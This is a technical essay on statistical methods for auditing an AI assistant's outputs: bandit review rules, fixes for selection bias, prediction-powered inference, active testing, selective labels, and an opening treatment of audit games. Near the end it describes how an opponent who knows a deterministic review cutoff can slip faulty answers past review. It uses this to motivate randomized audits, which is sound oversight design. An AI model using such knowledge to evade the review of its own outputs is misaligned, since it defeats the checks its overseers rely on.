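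Giving up on a category can be the right choice. Wei shows that, for a decision-maker who discounts future rewards, the best cutoff for giving up is lenient while the record is short and gets stricter as evidence accumulates. A greedy rule uses the same cutoff after five checks as after 5,000.

### Checking only the likeliest fraud

Most review systems use the features of each item to score it, and the same problem can arise there in a less obvious form. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study insurers, who typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. (A tax office that audited only the returns with the highest predicted yield would run the same risk.) In their main simulation, each claim has two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, which lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of fraud is

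1/(1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)).

The insurer has to learn the weights θ₁ and θ₂. After each investigation, it updates its posterior, a probability distribution over the possible weights. Revelas and colleagues call a selection strategy consistent if the posterior concentrates on the true weights as the number of investigations grows without limit. Formally, for every bounded continuous function h, the posterior average of h(θ) must converge with probability 1 to h evaluated at the true θ.

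Each strategy ran 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The true weights were 1 and 1, and the starting guess was 2 and 1. The strategy of always investigating the likeliest fraud chose a claim with x₁ = x₂ = 1 every time. The probability of fraud for that claim depends only on the sum of the weights, so the results show that the sum is about 2, but weights of 2 and 0, or 3 and −1, fit them as well as 1 and 1. The estimates settled on wrong values. They should end up near 1.5 and 0.5, because the data correct the sum but leave the guessed difference of 1 unchanged. With those weights, the insurer would estimate an 82% probability of fraud for a claim with only the first characteristic and 62% for one with only the second, when the true probability is 73% for both.

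Revelas and colleagues prove that the insurer can update its posterior as if it had picked the claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on past results. The update is therefore correct, and better arithmetic would not help because the insurer has not collected the data it needs to find the answer.

The alternative from Revelas and colleagues picks claims at random, with probability proportional to the predicted probability of fraud. In the same simulation, this strategy chose varied claims, and its estimates converged to the true weights. The researchers conjecture that a strategy is consistent whenever the average of the matrix xxᵀ over the investigated claims converges to a fixed, invertible matrix. With two characteristics, this requires that the investigated claims do not all lie on one line through the origin. Nobody has proved the conjecture or the consistency of the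 randomized strategy, so the evidence that the strategy is consistent is a simulation with two weights and a correct formula.

The randomized strategy also catches less fraud. The greedy strategy kept choosing the kind of claim most likely to be fraudulent, so 88% of its investigations found fraud. If claims are spread evenly over the possible values, the randomized strategy finds fraud in 73% of its investigations, and a plain lottery finds it in 72%. An insurer that only wanted to catch fraud would do better here with the greedy strategy, despite its inconsistency, at least until such claims ran out and it had to rank the others.

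When faults are rare, choosing answers in proportion to their risk finds more faults than choosing uniformly at random, but fewer than greedy choice. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 100,000 answers each have a 60% chance of being faulty, and the rest each have a 1% chance. In 100 checks, greedy choice finds 60 faults on average, choosing in proportion to risk finds about 23, and choosing uniformly at random finds between one and two.

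Revelas and colleagues also compared their strategy with Thompson sampling. In this test, claims differed in one characteristic, and the true probability of fraud ran from 50% at one end of its range to about 0.2% at the other. Thompson sampling treated the range as 50 separate options, so 1,000 investigations averaged 20 per option. It soon learned where fraud was common, but its estimates for the low-fraud options remained poor even in longer runs because it seldom chose them. Their randomized strategy had a large advantage because it used the correct formula with only one unknown weight, so every investigation improved its estimates for all claims. Slow learning about low rates does little harm if the goal is to catch fraud, but it matters when estimating the overall amount.

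### Missed clusters

Active learning can overlook a whole group of items while it refines a boundary elsewhere. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example, restated here with risk scores. The learner must choose a cutoff and treat every answer that scores above it as faulty.

| Answers, from lowest to highest score | Share of all answers | True state |
|---|---|---|
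| Group 1 | 45% | sound |
| Group 2 | 5% | faulty |
| Group 3 | 5% | lower half sound, upper half faulty |
| Group 4 | 45% | faulty |

The learner gets labels for a few random answers and then requests labels close to its current cutoff. If the random answers all come from groups 1 and 4, the first cutoff falls in group 3, and so does every later request. The final cutoff, in the middle of group 3, misclassifies all of group 2, or 5% of answers. A cutoff just below group 2 would misclassify only 2.5%. Even infinitely many labels would not correct this, because the learner treats group 2 as certainly sound and never requests a label there.

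Group 2 makes up 5% of answers, so 10 random labels miss it entirely 60% of the time, and 100 labels miss it 0.6% of the time. If the group made up 0.1% of answers, 100 labels would miss it 90% of the time.

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy first groups the unlabeled items into a tree of clusters by similarity. It then labels random items from each cluster, splits the clusters that turn out to be mixed, and moves on from those that look pure. If a few nearly pure clusters cover the data, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the number of clusters. The method can waste labels on a cluster that stays mixed however it is split. Suppose cluster A has 5% of its items in the minority class and cluster B has 50%. The method takes ten times as many labels from B, but random sampling does better if splitting A would yield purer parts and splitting B would not. Another remedy is to reweight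 the labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, shows that this makes active learning consistent.

### Runaway feedback

A rule can also go wrong by counting the faults found in each category without dividing by the number of checks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area is proportional to the number of crimes on record there, and each crime the officer finds adds to that number. If the areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the second area. If the rates are equal, chance and the starting record determine the long-run split of patrols, and every split is equally likely if each area starts with one recorded crime.

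Picking at random in proportion to a score worked in the insurance simulation, but it fails here because the score is a count that grows with the number of visits. A company that ranked categories by total faults found would make the same error.

How bad the result is depends on the aim. Sending every patrol to the 11% area is the best way to find crime, but Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime and the record to show the true rates. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, one area should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with 100%.

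Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because these reports arrive no matter where the officer goes. User complaints could do the same for an AI assistant. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the share its crime rate warrants. But this assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, and users often cannot tell that an answer is wrong.

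Ensign and colleagues propose removing crimes from the data in proportion to how heavily the police patrol each area. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, the split of patrols then settled near the true proportions of crime.

### Rare but severe losses in rules that explore

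Upper confidence bound rules and Thompson sampling never abandon a category permanently, but they can neglect it for a very long time. When the fault rates are fixed, the lowest average regret a reliable rule can achieve grows in proportion to log T, where T is the number of checks. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that rules tuned to reach this minimum occasionally have very large regret. For typical continuous outcomes, such as measurements with bell-shaped noise, the chance that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x.

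Verdicts of "faulty" or "sound" are less dangerous. For a leading upper confidence bound rule, the chance falls roughly as 1/xᵏ, with

k = ln(1 − p₁)/ln(1 − p₂),

where p₁ is the highest fault rate and p₂ the second highest. For rates of 30% and 10%, k is 3.4, so a tenfold larger regret is about 2,400 times less likely. For 11% and 10%, k is 1.1, and a tenfold larger regret is only about 13 times less likely. In that case, though, each misdirected check costs very little.

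Large regret nearly always starts with unlucky results from the best category. Keeping a rule away from that category for most of T checks takes a number of unlucky results proportional to log T. An inferior category would need a number of lucky results proportional to T to look best for that long, which is far less likely.

The tail gets heavier when faults come in runs, as they probably do in AI output, where one outdated document can cause faults in many answers in a row. For two categories with fault rates of 80% and 70%, the tail exponent k is 1.34 if verdicts are independent. It drops to 0.58 if, in the 80% category, the chance of a fault is 87.5% after a faulty answer and 50% after a sound one. When k is below 1, even the average regret grows as a power of T rather than logarithmically.

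### When greedy choice is enough

In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) argue that deliberate exploration is often unnecessary. In their setting, cases such as patients arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker chooses an action for each, such as one of two treatments. The outcome depends on the patient's features. A greedy rule gives each patient the treatment with the better predicted outcome, and because patients differ, both treatments keep getting used.

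Greedy choice works under a condition that Bastani and colleagues call covariate diversity. For every direction u in the space of features, the cases with xᵀu ≥ 0 must still vary in all directions. Specifically, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, counting only those cases, must be at least some λ₀ > 0. Given this and some standard assumptions, greedy choice between two actions has regret proportional to log T, and no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that greedy choice almost matches the best possible rate on the same problem when the data are diverse enough. Experiments also seem to support greedy choice. Bastani and colleagues cite a test by Bietti and colleagues in which it beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

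The condition fails if the model contains a constant term, such as a baseline fault rate. A low enough baseline can make an option look worse for every possible case, so the greedy rule never tries it again. The two-category example contains only baselines, so this result does not cover it.

The condition also guarantees little when faults are rare. Suppose a feature equals +1 when an answer cites a court case and −1 otherwise, and one answer in 10,000 cites a court case. Then λ₀ cannot exceed 0.0001. The regret bound is proportional to 1/λ₀², so it is a million times larger than it could be if one answer in ten cited a case. Such bounds are loose, and the real harm would be much smaller. But if a fault is so new that the feature identifying it has never appeared, λ₀ is zero and there is no guarantee.

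Unlike the doctor, who must treat whoever comes in, the company can choose which 500 of 100,000 answers to review, and a greedy rule will pick 500 similar ones. In the insurance simulation, the greedy strategy could choose the same claim 1,000 times because claims of every kind were assumed to be always available. Variety in what arrives is therefore weak protection unless the cases people check are also varied.

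### What the remedies cost

The table uses the two-category example to compare the remedies roughly. The second column assumes that the rule already favors B correctly, and gives the number of faults the company would miss in a year of 182,500 checks when the remedy sends some of them to A. The third column assumes that the rule is wrongly neglecting B after 100,000 checks, and gives the median number of checks until B's next fault.

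| Remedy | Faults missed in a year | Checks until B's next fault |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy choice | 0 | never found |
| Random floor of 5% | 910 | 90 |
| Random share of 10/t at check t | 11 | 59,000 |
| At least 1% of checks in each category | 365 | 230 |
| Monthly restart with 20 checks per category | 48 | 7,600 |

All these losses are small compared with the 36,500 faults a year that the company misses if it is stuck on A. The random floor loses less than 2% of the roughly 55,000 faults that the company would catch with perfect knowledge.

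Decaying exploration is the remedy that needs the fewest extra checks, and it suits a world that stays the same. However, mistakes take longer to correct as the record gets older, and 59,000 checks are about four months of work. A mistake can also last forever if exploration decays too fast. For example, if the random share shrinks as 1/t², the total number of random checks stays finite. Fan and Glynn show that doubling the exploration in upper confidence bound rules doubles k. It also doubles the average regret, which still grows only as log T. With fault rates of 11% and 10%, a tenfold larger regret then becomes about 160 times less likely, instead of 13 times.

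The simplest diversity requirement is a minimum number of checks for each category. Bastani and colleagues propose a method called Greedy-First, which is designed to explore less. It starts with greedy choice, tests whether the cases assigned to each action vary enough, and switches to a rule with forced exploration only if they don't. Either method protects only the categories or features that someone has thought to include. A random draw from the whole output can reach faults that nobody has listed, but it reaches small categories slowly. With 25 random checks a day, a category that makes up 0.1% of the output gets one check every 40 days on average.

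Drift, a change in the true fault rates, makes old evidence misleading. Suppose B had 1,000 clean checks before an update to the assistant raised its fault rate to 30%. B then needs about 500 new checks before its overall average fault rate passes A's 10%. Under the 5% floor, B gets that many only after 20,000 checks in total, or 40 days. Restarting from an empty record removes this delay but also discards sound evidence. With 100 categories, making 20 checks of each after a restart takes reviewers four days.

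Forgetting old records gradually is gentler, but it does not work with every rule. When Ensign and colleagues deleted a random 1% of records after each round, patrols still ended up in one area. In their model, an area that loses its last record never gets another visit. If a rule instead starts each category from a uniform prior, the estimate for a neglected category moves back toward 50% as the old checks fade, and the rule sends reviewers there again.

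The company needs a minimum rate of random checks in every category to detect gradual drift, even if it saves effort by restarting only when drift appears. For a new version of the assistant, it can schedule the restart for the release date.

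## The statistics of selection bias and its correction

A rule that keeps exploring will eventually correct its estimates for each category, but simply dividing the faults found by the checks made can still give a misleading fault rate. This rate is biased when reviewers check an unrepresentative set of answers and, less obviously, when a category's early results determine how many more checks it gets.

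### Checks that do not represent the whole

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, and 40% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the other 900 are faulty. Then 58 outputs are faulty, a true rate of 5.8%. Reviewers check 80 flagged outputs and 20 others, picked at random within each group. On average they find 32 faults in the flagged group and 0.4 in the other, so the raw rate is 32.4%, more than five times the true rate. This selection bias would be just as large in a bigger sample with the same proportions.

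Inverse probability weighting removes the bias by counting each checked item as one divided by its selection probability:

estimated fault rate = (1/N) × Σ Y/π,

where N is the number of outputs, the sum runs over the checked ones, Y is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one, and π is the selection probability. A flagged output had an 80% chance of a check, so it counts as 1.25 outputs. An unflagged one had a chance of 20 in 900, so it counts as 45. The expected total is 32 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 45 = 58 faulty outputs, or 5.8%. The method works because an item that reviewers check with probability π, and then count 1/π times, contributes exactly its own value on average.

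The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate is seldom close to the true 5.8%. Each fault that the reviewers find among the unflagged outputs adds 45 to the estimated number of faulty outputs, which raises the estimated rate by 4.5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the time, they find no faults in the 20 unflagged outputs they check, and the estimate is near 4%. They find one fault 28% of the time, which puts the estimate near 8.5%, and two or more 6% of the time, which puts it at about 13% or higher.

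Other ways of splitting the 100 checks do better. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the corrected estimate.

| Flagged checks | Unflagged checks | Faults found on average | Raw fault rate | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 32.4 | 32.4% | 2.8 points |
| 69 | 31 | 28.2 | 28.2% | 2.2 points |
| 28 | 72 | 12.6 | 12.6% | 1.6 points |
| about 10 (lottery) | about 90 | 5.8 | 5.8% | 2.2 points |

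The 80/20 split gives a less precise estimate than a plain lottery, even after the correction. The 28/72 split, known as Neyman allocation, is the most precise. The 69/31 split makes each output's selection probability proportional to its chance of being faulty, much like the randomized strategy that Revelas and colleagues proposed for insurers. It matches the lottery's precision and finds nearly five times as many faults, so it looks like a good choice for a team that wants both, as long as the classifier's probabilities are about right.

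The correction needs every item to have a selection probability above zero. The company must also record that probability when it selects the item, because the classifier's scores may change before anyone computes the estimate. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) describes two ways to adapt a rule that always picks the highest-scoring items. The rule can draw items at random with probabilities that rise with the score, or it can make a share of its picks at random, as ε-greedy does. Researchers have also tried unbiased sampling on tax-audit records.

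When the minimum chance of a check is low, some checked answers still get large weights. If the company makes 25 of its 500 daily checks at random among 100,000 answers, an answer that the scores would never select has a 0.025% chance of being checked, so it counts as 4,000 answers if it is. Finding a fault in one such answer moves that day's estimate by 4 percentage points. Over 40 days the company makes 1,000 random checks, and one such fault moves the combined estimate by only 0.1 percentage points.

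### Categories that early bad luck cuts short

The other bias can arise even when all the items in a category are alike. Suppose half the answers in each of two categories, A and B, are faulty, so each check is like tossing a fair coin. A reviewer checks one answer from each category, then a third from whichever category has shown more faults, choosing at random if they are tied. The first two checks have four possible results, all equally likely.

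| First answer from A | First answer from B | Third check | A's expected fault rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | sound | A | 75% |
| sound | faulty | B | 0% |
| faulty | faulty | either | 87.5% |
| sound | sound | either | 12.5% |

The last column averages 43.75% rather than the true 50% because further checks correct a lucky start more often than an unlucky one.

Nie and colleagues prove that every category's average is biased low or, at best, unbiased when the selection rule meets two conditions. A better record must never make the rule less likely to choose a category, and when the rule does not choose a category, that category's results must not affect which of the others it picks. The proof covers greedy choice, ε-greedy and a leading upper confidence bound rule, and they extend it to Thompson sampling. In their simulations with five options and 100 draws, at least three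 of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the rule. The bias barely fades with greedy choice, which can permanently stop choosing an option.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias of any one category:

bias = −Cov(average, number of checks) / E(number of checks).

It follows because each check is chosen before its verdict is known, so the expected number of faults found is the true rate times the expected number of checks. In the example, A gets 1.5 checks on average and the covariance is 0.09375, so the bias is −0.0625, which lowers the expected estimate from 50% to 43.75%.

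The formula also shows how the bias can change sign. Suppose a reviewer checks a category until finding the first fault, then reports one fault divided by the number of checks. A high average now goes with few checks. For a true rate p, the expected report is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), so a fault rate of 5% would be reported as 15.8% on average.

Choosing what to report after seeing the results also inflates the reported figure. If ten categories all have a 10% fault rate and each gets 20 checks, the highest of the ten observed rates averages about 21%. A manager who asks for the worst category will therefore tend to get an exaggerated number.

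Nie and colleagues state in their paper's title that adaptively collected data have negative bias. Shin and colleagues call that title misleading for practitioners. They prove that under one rule designed to find the best option, the average for the reported option is always too high. The rule adaptively chooses what to sample, when to stop and what to report. The two results are compatible because Nie and colleagues consider a category and an end date fixed in advance. A team, however, usually wants to know about the category that its rule singled out.

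How large the downward bias is depends on how much the rule explores, as Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, show for upper confidence bound rules that score an option by its average plus f/√n. After many checks, the bias measured in standard errors is about

−cσ/f,

where σ is the standard deviation of single outcomes. The constant c is 1 for an inferior option and 1 − 1/k for each of k options tied for best. For a single best option it is zero, and the bias vanishes much faster. In UCB1, f is √(2 ln T) after T checks, which grows so slowly that the bias hardly shrinks.

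Suppose three categories tie for the highest fault rate, which is exactly at a legal limit, and the company tests whether the rate in one of them is below that limit. With σ = 0.99, a test designed to be wrong 5% of the time would wrongly declare the category safe 6.8% of the time after 1,000 checks and 6.6% of the time after 10,000. For verdicts of "faulty" or "sound", σ is at most 0.5, and the same formula gives at most 5.9% after 1,000 checks, though the proof covers only bell-shaped outcomes. A two-sided test, which checks for a difference from the limit in either direction, largely avoids this problem because the errors on the two sides cancel. For inferior options, Wang and colleagues consider the small number of samples a bigger problem than the bias.

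More exploration reduces the bias but means missing more faults. Within this family of rules, the bias, measured in standard errors, is inversely proportional to the square root of regret, so halving the bias requires about four times the regret.

Nie and colleagues tested several corrections on samples of 8 to 40 draws. For ε-greedy with ε at 10%, inverse probability weighting removed the bias, but its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected average. Making every check twice, using one result to guide the rule and the other for the estimate, also removed the bias but raised the error by 23% to 35%. Their own method estimates the true rates as those that make the data most likely, given the rule's sequence of choices. It cut the error by 6% to 48%, but it requires knowing the rule exactly and adding noise to its choices.

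Wang and colleagues point out that weighting does not work for UCB1 and similar rules, because these rules pick the next option deterministically and every other option has a selection probability of zero. They suggest subtracting the bias that their formula predicts, but this requires estimates of σ and of the number of tied options.

For a company with thousands of checks per category, unrepresentative selection is probably a much larger problem than early bad luck. In the example with flagged outputs, it accounted for 26.6 points of bias. Early bad luck matters most for categories with few checks, which are often the ones a team knows least about.

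### Combining AI predictions with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels to correct an AI judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. The version in Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimates an average as

Ȳ + λ(F − F̄),

where Ȳ is the average human verdict on the checked items, F̄ is the AI's average on the same items, F is its average on the unchecked ones, and λ sets how much the predictions count. If the AI is too harsh by the same amount everywhere, the error appears in both F and F̄ and cancels.

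Suppose people find 6% of 500 randomly chosen answers faulty, and the AI judge marks 10% of those 500 as faulty but only 9% of the rest. The sample seems to contain slightly more bad answers than the rest, so with λ = 1 the estimate drops from 6% to 5%. With λ = 0, the AI judge's marks have no effect and the estimate stays at 6%.

The original method always used λ = 1, which can make the estimate worse if the AI judge is poor. When there are many more unchecked items than checked ones, the estimate's variance is approximately Var(Y − λf) divided by the number of human labels, where Y is the human verdict and f is the AI's. This variance is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), where it equals (1 − ρ²) times the variance from human labels alone. Here ρ is the correlation between the AI and human verdicts. The table is for the case where the AI and human verdicts have equal variance.

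| Correlation ρ | Relative variance with λ = 1 | Relative variance with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

When the correlation between predictions and human labels is 0.8, 500 human labels combined with the predictions give about the same precision as 1,400 labels alone. At 0.3, using the predictions in full is worse than ignoring them, but weighting them by a tuned λ still helps a little. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the best λ from the data and show that, with large samples, the result is essentially never worse than ignoring the predictions or using them in full.

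*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses a tuned version for the same reason. The ordinary version removes the bias of a language model's measurements but does not guarantee a more precise result. The paper sorts messages into categories and uses the same λ for every category because the categories are parts of one whole.

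Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample. If reviewers check mainly flagged answers, the correction reflects the AI's errors on flagged answers and may be wrong for the rest. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, add inverse weighting so that the choice of labels can depend on the predictions. An unchecked item contributes the AI's prediction f, and a checked one contributes

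f + (Y − f)/π.

The estimate is the average over all n items, and its variance is

(1/n) × [Var(Y) + E((Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))].

An item adds nothing to the second term if the AI's prediction is right, however rarely people check such items. Labels should therefore go to the items the AI is likely to get wrong. Zrnic and Candès set π in proportion to u, the AI's estimate of the size of its own error. For a yes-or-no verdict, u is 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the AI's probability of "faulty", so u is 1 when the AI is undecided and close to 0 when it is confident. The method also works for quantiles and regression coefficients, and a sequential version updates the model as labels arrive.

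For yes-or-no verdicts, making π strictly proportional to u does not minimize the variance. If the AI has a chance e of being wrong about an item, that item adds about e/π to the variance. When π is proportional to e, the total is the same as under a lottery with the same number of labels, which is why the 69/31 split in the first table was no more precise than a lottery. The variance is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of e, which shifts labels back toward items that the AI is fairly sure about. Zrnic and Candès report saving over 80% of labels in experiments, but only compared with classical methods, which do not use the AI's predictions.

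Bad estimates of uncertainty can also make the method worse than checking answers uniformly at random. Suppose the AI judge is almost certain that a group of answers is sound, so each gets a 0.1% chance of a check, but 2% of them are faulty. Each fault a reviewer finds in that group then counts as 1,000. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide confidence intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, treat the AI's scores only as a starting point. Their method learns the smooth function from score to selection probability that gives the lowest variance. A floor under π is a cruder safeguard, but it limits the largest weight whatever the scores.

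### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply the same idea to measuring how well a finished model performs. The quantity of interest is the model's average loss on a test set, where loss is a number that grows with the size of the error. Labels come one at a time, and no item gets a second one. If the test set has N items and the budget is M labels, the m-th label gets the weight

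v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the rule picked that item from those remaining. The estimate is the average of weight times loss. Under a lottery, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With 1,000 items and 100 labels, a first item that was five times as likely to be picked as under a lottery has a weight of 0.28, and one that was a fifth as likely has a weight of 4.6.

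The ideal rule would pick each item with probability proportional to its true loss. An item with twice the loss would then get roughly half the weight, and a single label would give the exact average. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, called a surrogate. The tested model estimates its own losses poorly because its largest losses often come from mistakes it makes with high confidence.

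One active testing experiment used an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. Using the classifier's own uncertainty to choose test items gave a worse estimate than choosing them at random. The best surrogate tried was a random forest, a simpler kind of model that needs less compute. It helped because it made different mistakes from the classifier, though it was not necessarily more accurate. With full training sets and groups of similar networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on the two easier image datasets and about half as many on the hardest.

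A rule for choosing which items to label can be good for training a model but bad for testing it. BALD gives a score of zero to a joke that half of all reviewers find offensive. But the model will often be wrong about such jokes, and its average loss includes those errors. In a direct comparison, even choosing test items by the classifier's own uncertainty worked better than choosing them by the quantity BALD uses.

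Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, so that a badly calibrated surrogate could not produce enormous weights.

### What nobody can learn from unchecked groups

If reviewers check only the 100 flagged outputs, the weighted estimate is 4.0%, because it includes the 40 flagged faults but misses the 18 unflagged ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, when a rule never selects some items, the weighted estimate of the average loss is too low by exactly the amount those items would have contributed. Prediction-powered methods replace the missing verdicts with the AI's own predictions, which improves the estimate only if the predictions are right.

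Weighting cannot solve this, because none of the 900 unflagged outputs were checked. The records would be the same whether all of them were sound or all were faulty. Without further assumptions, the overall fault rate could be anywhere between 4% and 94%. If the company assumes that unflagged outputs are no more likely to be faulty than flagged ones, the upper limit falls to 40%. Checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs would narrow the range much more. For instance, if 150 such checks found no faults, the company could be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of the unflagged outputs are faulty.

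In the selective labels problem, past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. Wei reports that Kilbertus and colleagues showed that data collected under a fixed cutoff can make all later policies worse than necessary, while data from a policy with some randomness make it possible to learn the best policy.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why standard corrections often fail here. Experts skip the cases that look clearly harmless to them, so those cases have a selection probability close to zero. If experts also react to information missing from the data, probabilities estimated from the data are wrong even for the cases they select. An allocation rule that draws items at random and logs the probabilities avoids this second problem, because the selection probabilities are known and don't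 have to be estimated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose relying on experts where they agree. They train a model to predict whether an expert would select a case. If the predicted probability is below a small threshold, they add the case to the training data with the label that the experts' decision implies. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate, and the outcome is known only for cases they investigate. With a 5% threshold, the method made no overall difference to accuracy on the real data, probably because workers had confidently dismissed only a small share of referrals. It helped a lot on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the researchers had defined the confident dismissals as correct.

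The artificial test therefore assumes that experts are right when they agree, which is the point in dispute. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception. The assumption seems especially risky for AI outputs, where a new kind of fault may look harmless to every reviewer. Their method would then train the classifier to label such outputs as sound.

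Other work looks for conclusions that hold whatever the missing labels are. These are often easier to reach when comparing two systems than when measuring one system's absolute performance. Suppose humans have checked 100 of 1,000 outputs, and two AI judges give the same verdict on 880 of the 900 unchecked ones. The missing labels for those 880 affect both judges' accuracy equally, so only the other 20 can change the difference between them, by at most 2 percentage points. If one judge is correct on over 20 more of the checked outputs than the other, it is therefore more accurate overall.

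Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without being less fair. They measure fairness by how similar the rates of positive decisions are in the two groups, which can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. Accuracy, however, depends on the missing outcomes. In some cases the data still show that the current algorithm is not among the best possible. Liu and colleagues then construct a single alternative that improves accuracy for both groups, without worsening fairness, whatever the missing outcomes are.

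Two further assumptions allow exact estimates instead of ranges. Selection must depend only on features in the data, and every kind of case must have a selection probability safely above zero. Both hold by design in a review system that logs selection probabilities and sets a minimum for them.

### Whether to correct the bias in training

The same weights can be used when the labels train a classifier or a reward model, but the evidence from Farquhar and colleagues on whether this helps is mixed. They trained several models on actively chosen labels, with and without weights that remove the selection bias. The weights helped linear regression, which came close to the best possible line after only a few labels. A neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits, did slightly worse with the weights. Variations with pictures of clothing, a different training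 method and a more balanced set of digits gave similar or slightly worse results with the weights.

This is surprising because the weights gave a more accurate measure of the network's loss, and training works by reducing the measured loss. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new examples. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which biases the measured loss upward. The two errors partly cancel, so removing one leaves the other uncancelled. Linear regression with two or three parameters can hardly overfit, so selection bias is nearly the whole error and removing it helps.

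The effect of oversampling unusual examples also depends on the type of model. A single straight line has to fit all the data, so too many unusual examples will tilt the whole line. In a neural network, an example mostly affects predictions for similar inputs, so the network can fit the unusual examples without much loss of accuracy elsewhere.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights when little overfitting is likely, when the selection probabilities are close to the ideal ones, or when some classes are much rarer than others. These rules of thumb come from small image models. A reward model has far more parameters, which suggests the weights would not help. But it may also be trained on each comparison only once or twice, which limits overfitting. A team could train it with and without the weights and compare the results on a weighted test set.

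The advice for measurement is much firmer. Once training is over, there is no overfitting for the selection bias to offset, so Farquhar and colleagues see little downside to using the weights and usually a benefit. The test labels must not have been used in training, because the weights correct for how reviewers chose the items, not for the model having already seen the answers. The company can therefore train its classifier on unweighted labels, but it should still log every selection probability and set aside a random subset of the labels to measure how well the classifier works.

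## Game theory of audits that can be predicted

Weighting can correct for how reviewers chose their items, but it assumes that the selection method doesn't affect which items are submitted. Someone who knows how the auditor chooses can change what they submit. Suppose the company reviews the 500 answers with the highest risk scores each day, and the cutoff usually falls at a score of 0.8. An opponent who knows this can submit faulty answers that score below the cutoff without having them reviewed. A better scoring model makes such answers harder to produce, but any that still score below the cutoff will also go unreviewed.

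When audits are random, the audited party cannot be sure that any action will go unchecked, even if it knows the audit probabilities. The auditor commits to a policy by fixing these probabilities in advance, assuming the audited party will learn them. The auditor keeps the result of the random draw secret until the audited party has acted.

### The audit game

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model cases such as a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The defender, here the hospital, has n targets it could audit and can audit one of them. It chooses target i with probability pᵢ and also sets a fine x between 0 and 1. The adversary learns the probabilities and the fine, then attacks one target. From attacking target i, the adversary expects

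pᵢ(Cᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)Gᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the payoff if the defender audits something else and Cᵢ is the payoff, before the fine, if the defender audits target i. The defender's payoff has the same form with its own values, minus a cost that grows with x. Harsh fines make for a fearful workplace, and the hospital pays that price whether or not it catches anyone. Missed violations cost it more than caught ones, because outsiders such as journalists eventually discover them.

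The adversary's best response is to attack the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender predicts this response to each possible policy and commits to the policy that serves it best. The outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. To find it, Blocki and colleagues take each target in turn, compute the best policy under which the adversary would attack that target, and keep the best of these policies. For a fixed fine, each step is a linear program that can be solved quickly. Choosing the fine as well is harder because the fine multiplies the audit probabilities, but their algorithm gets as close to the best policy as desired in a reasonable time. Apart from boundary cases, every target in the solution either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the adversary as the one it attacks. A dummy target with a payoff of zero can represent committing no violation.

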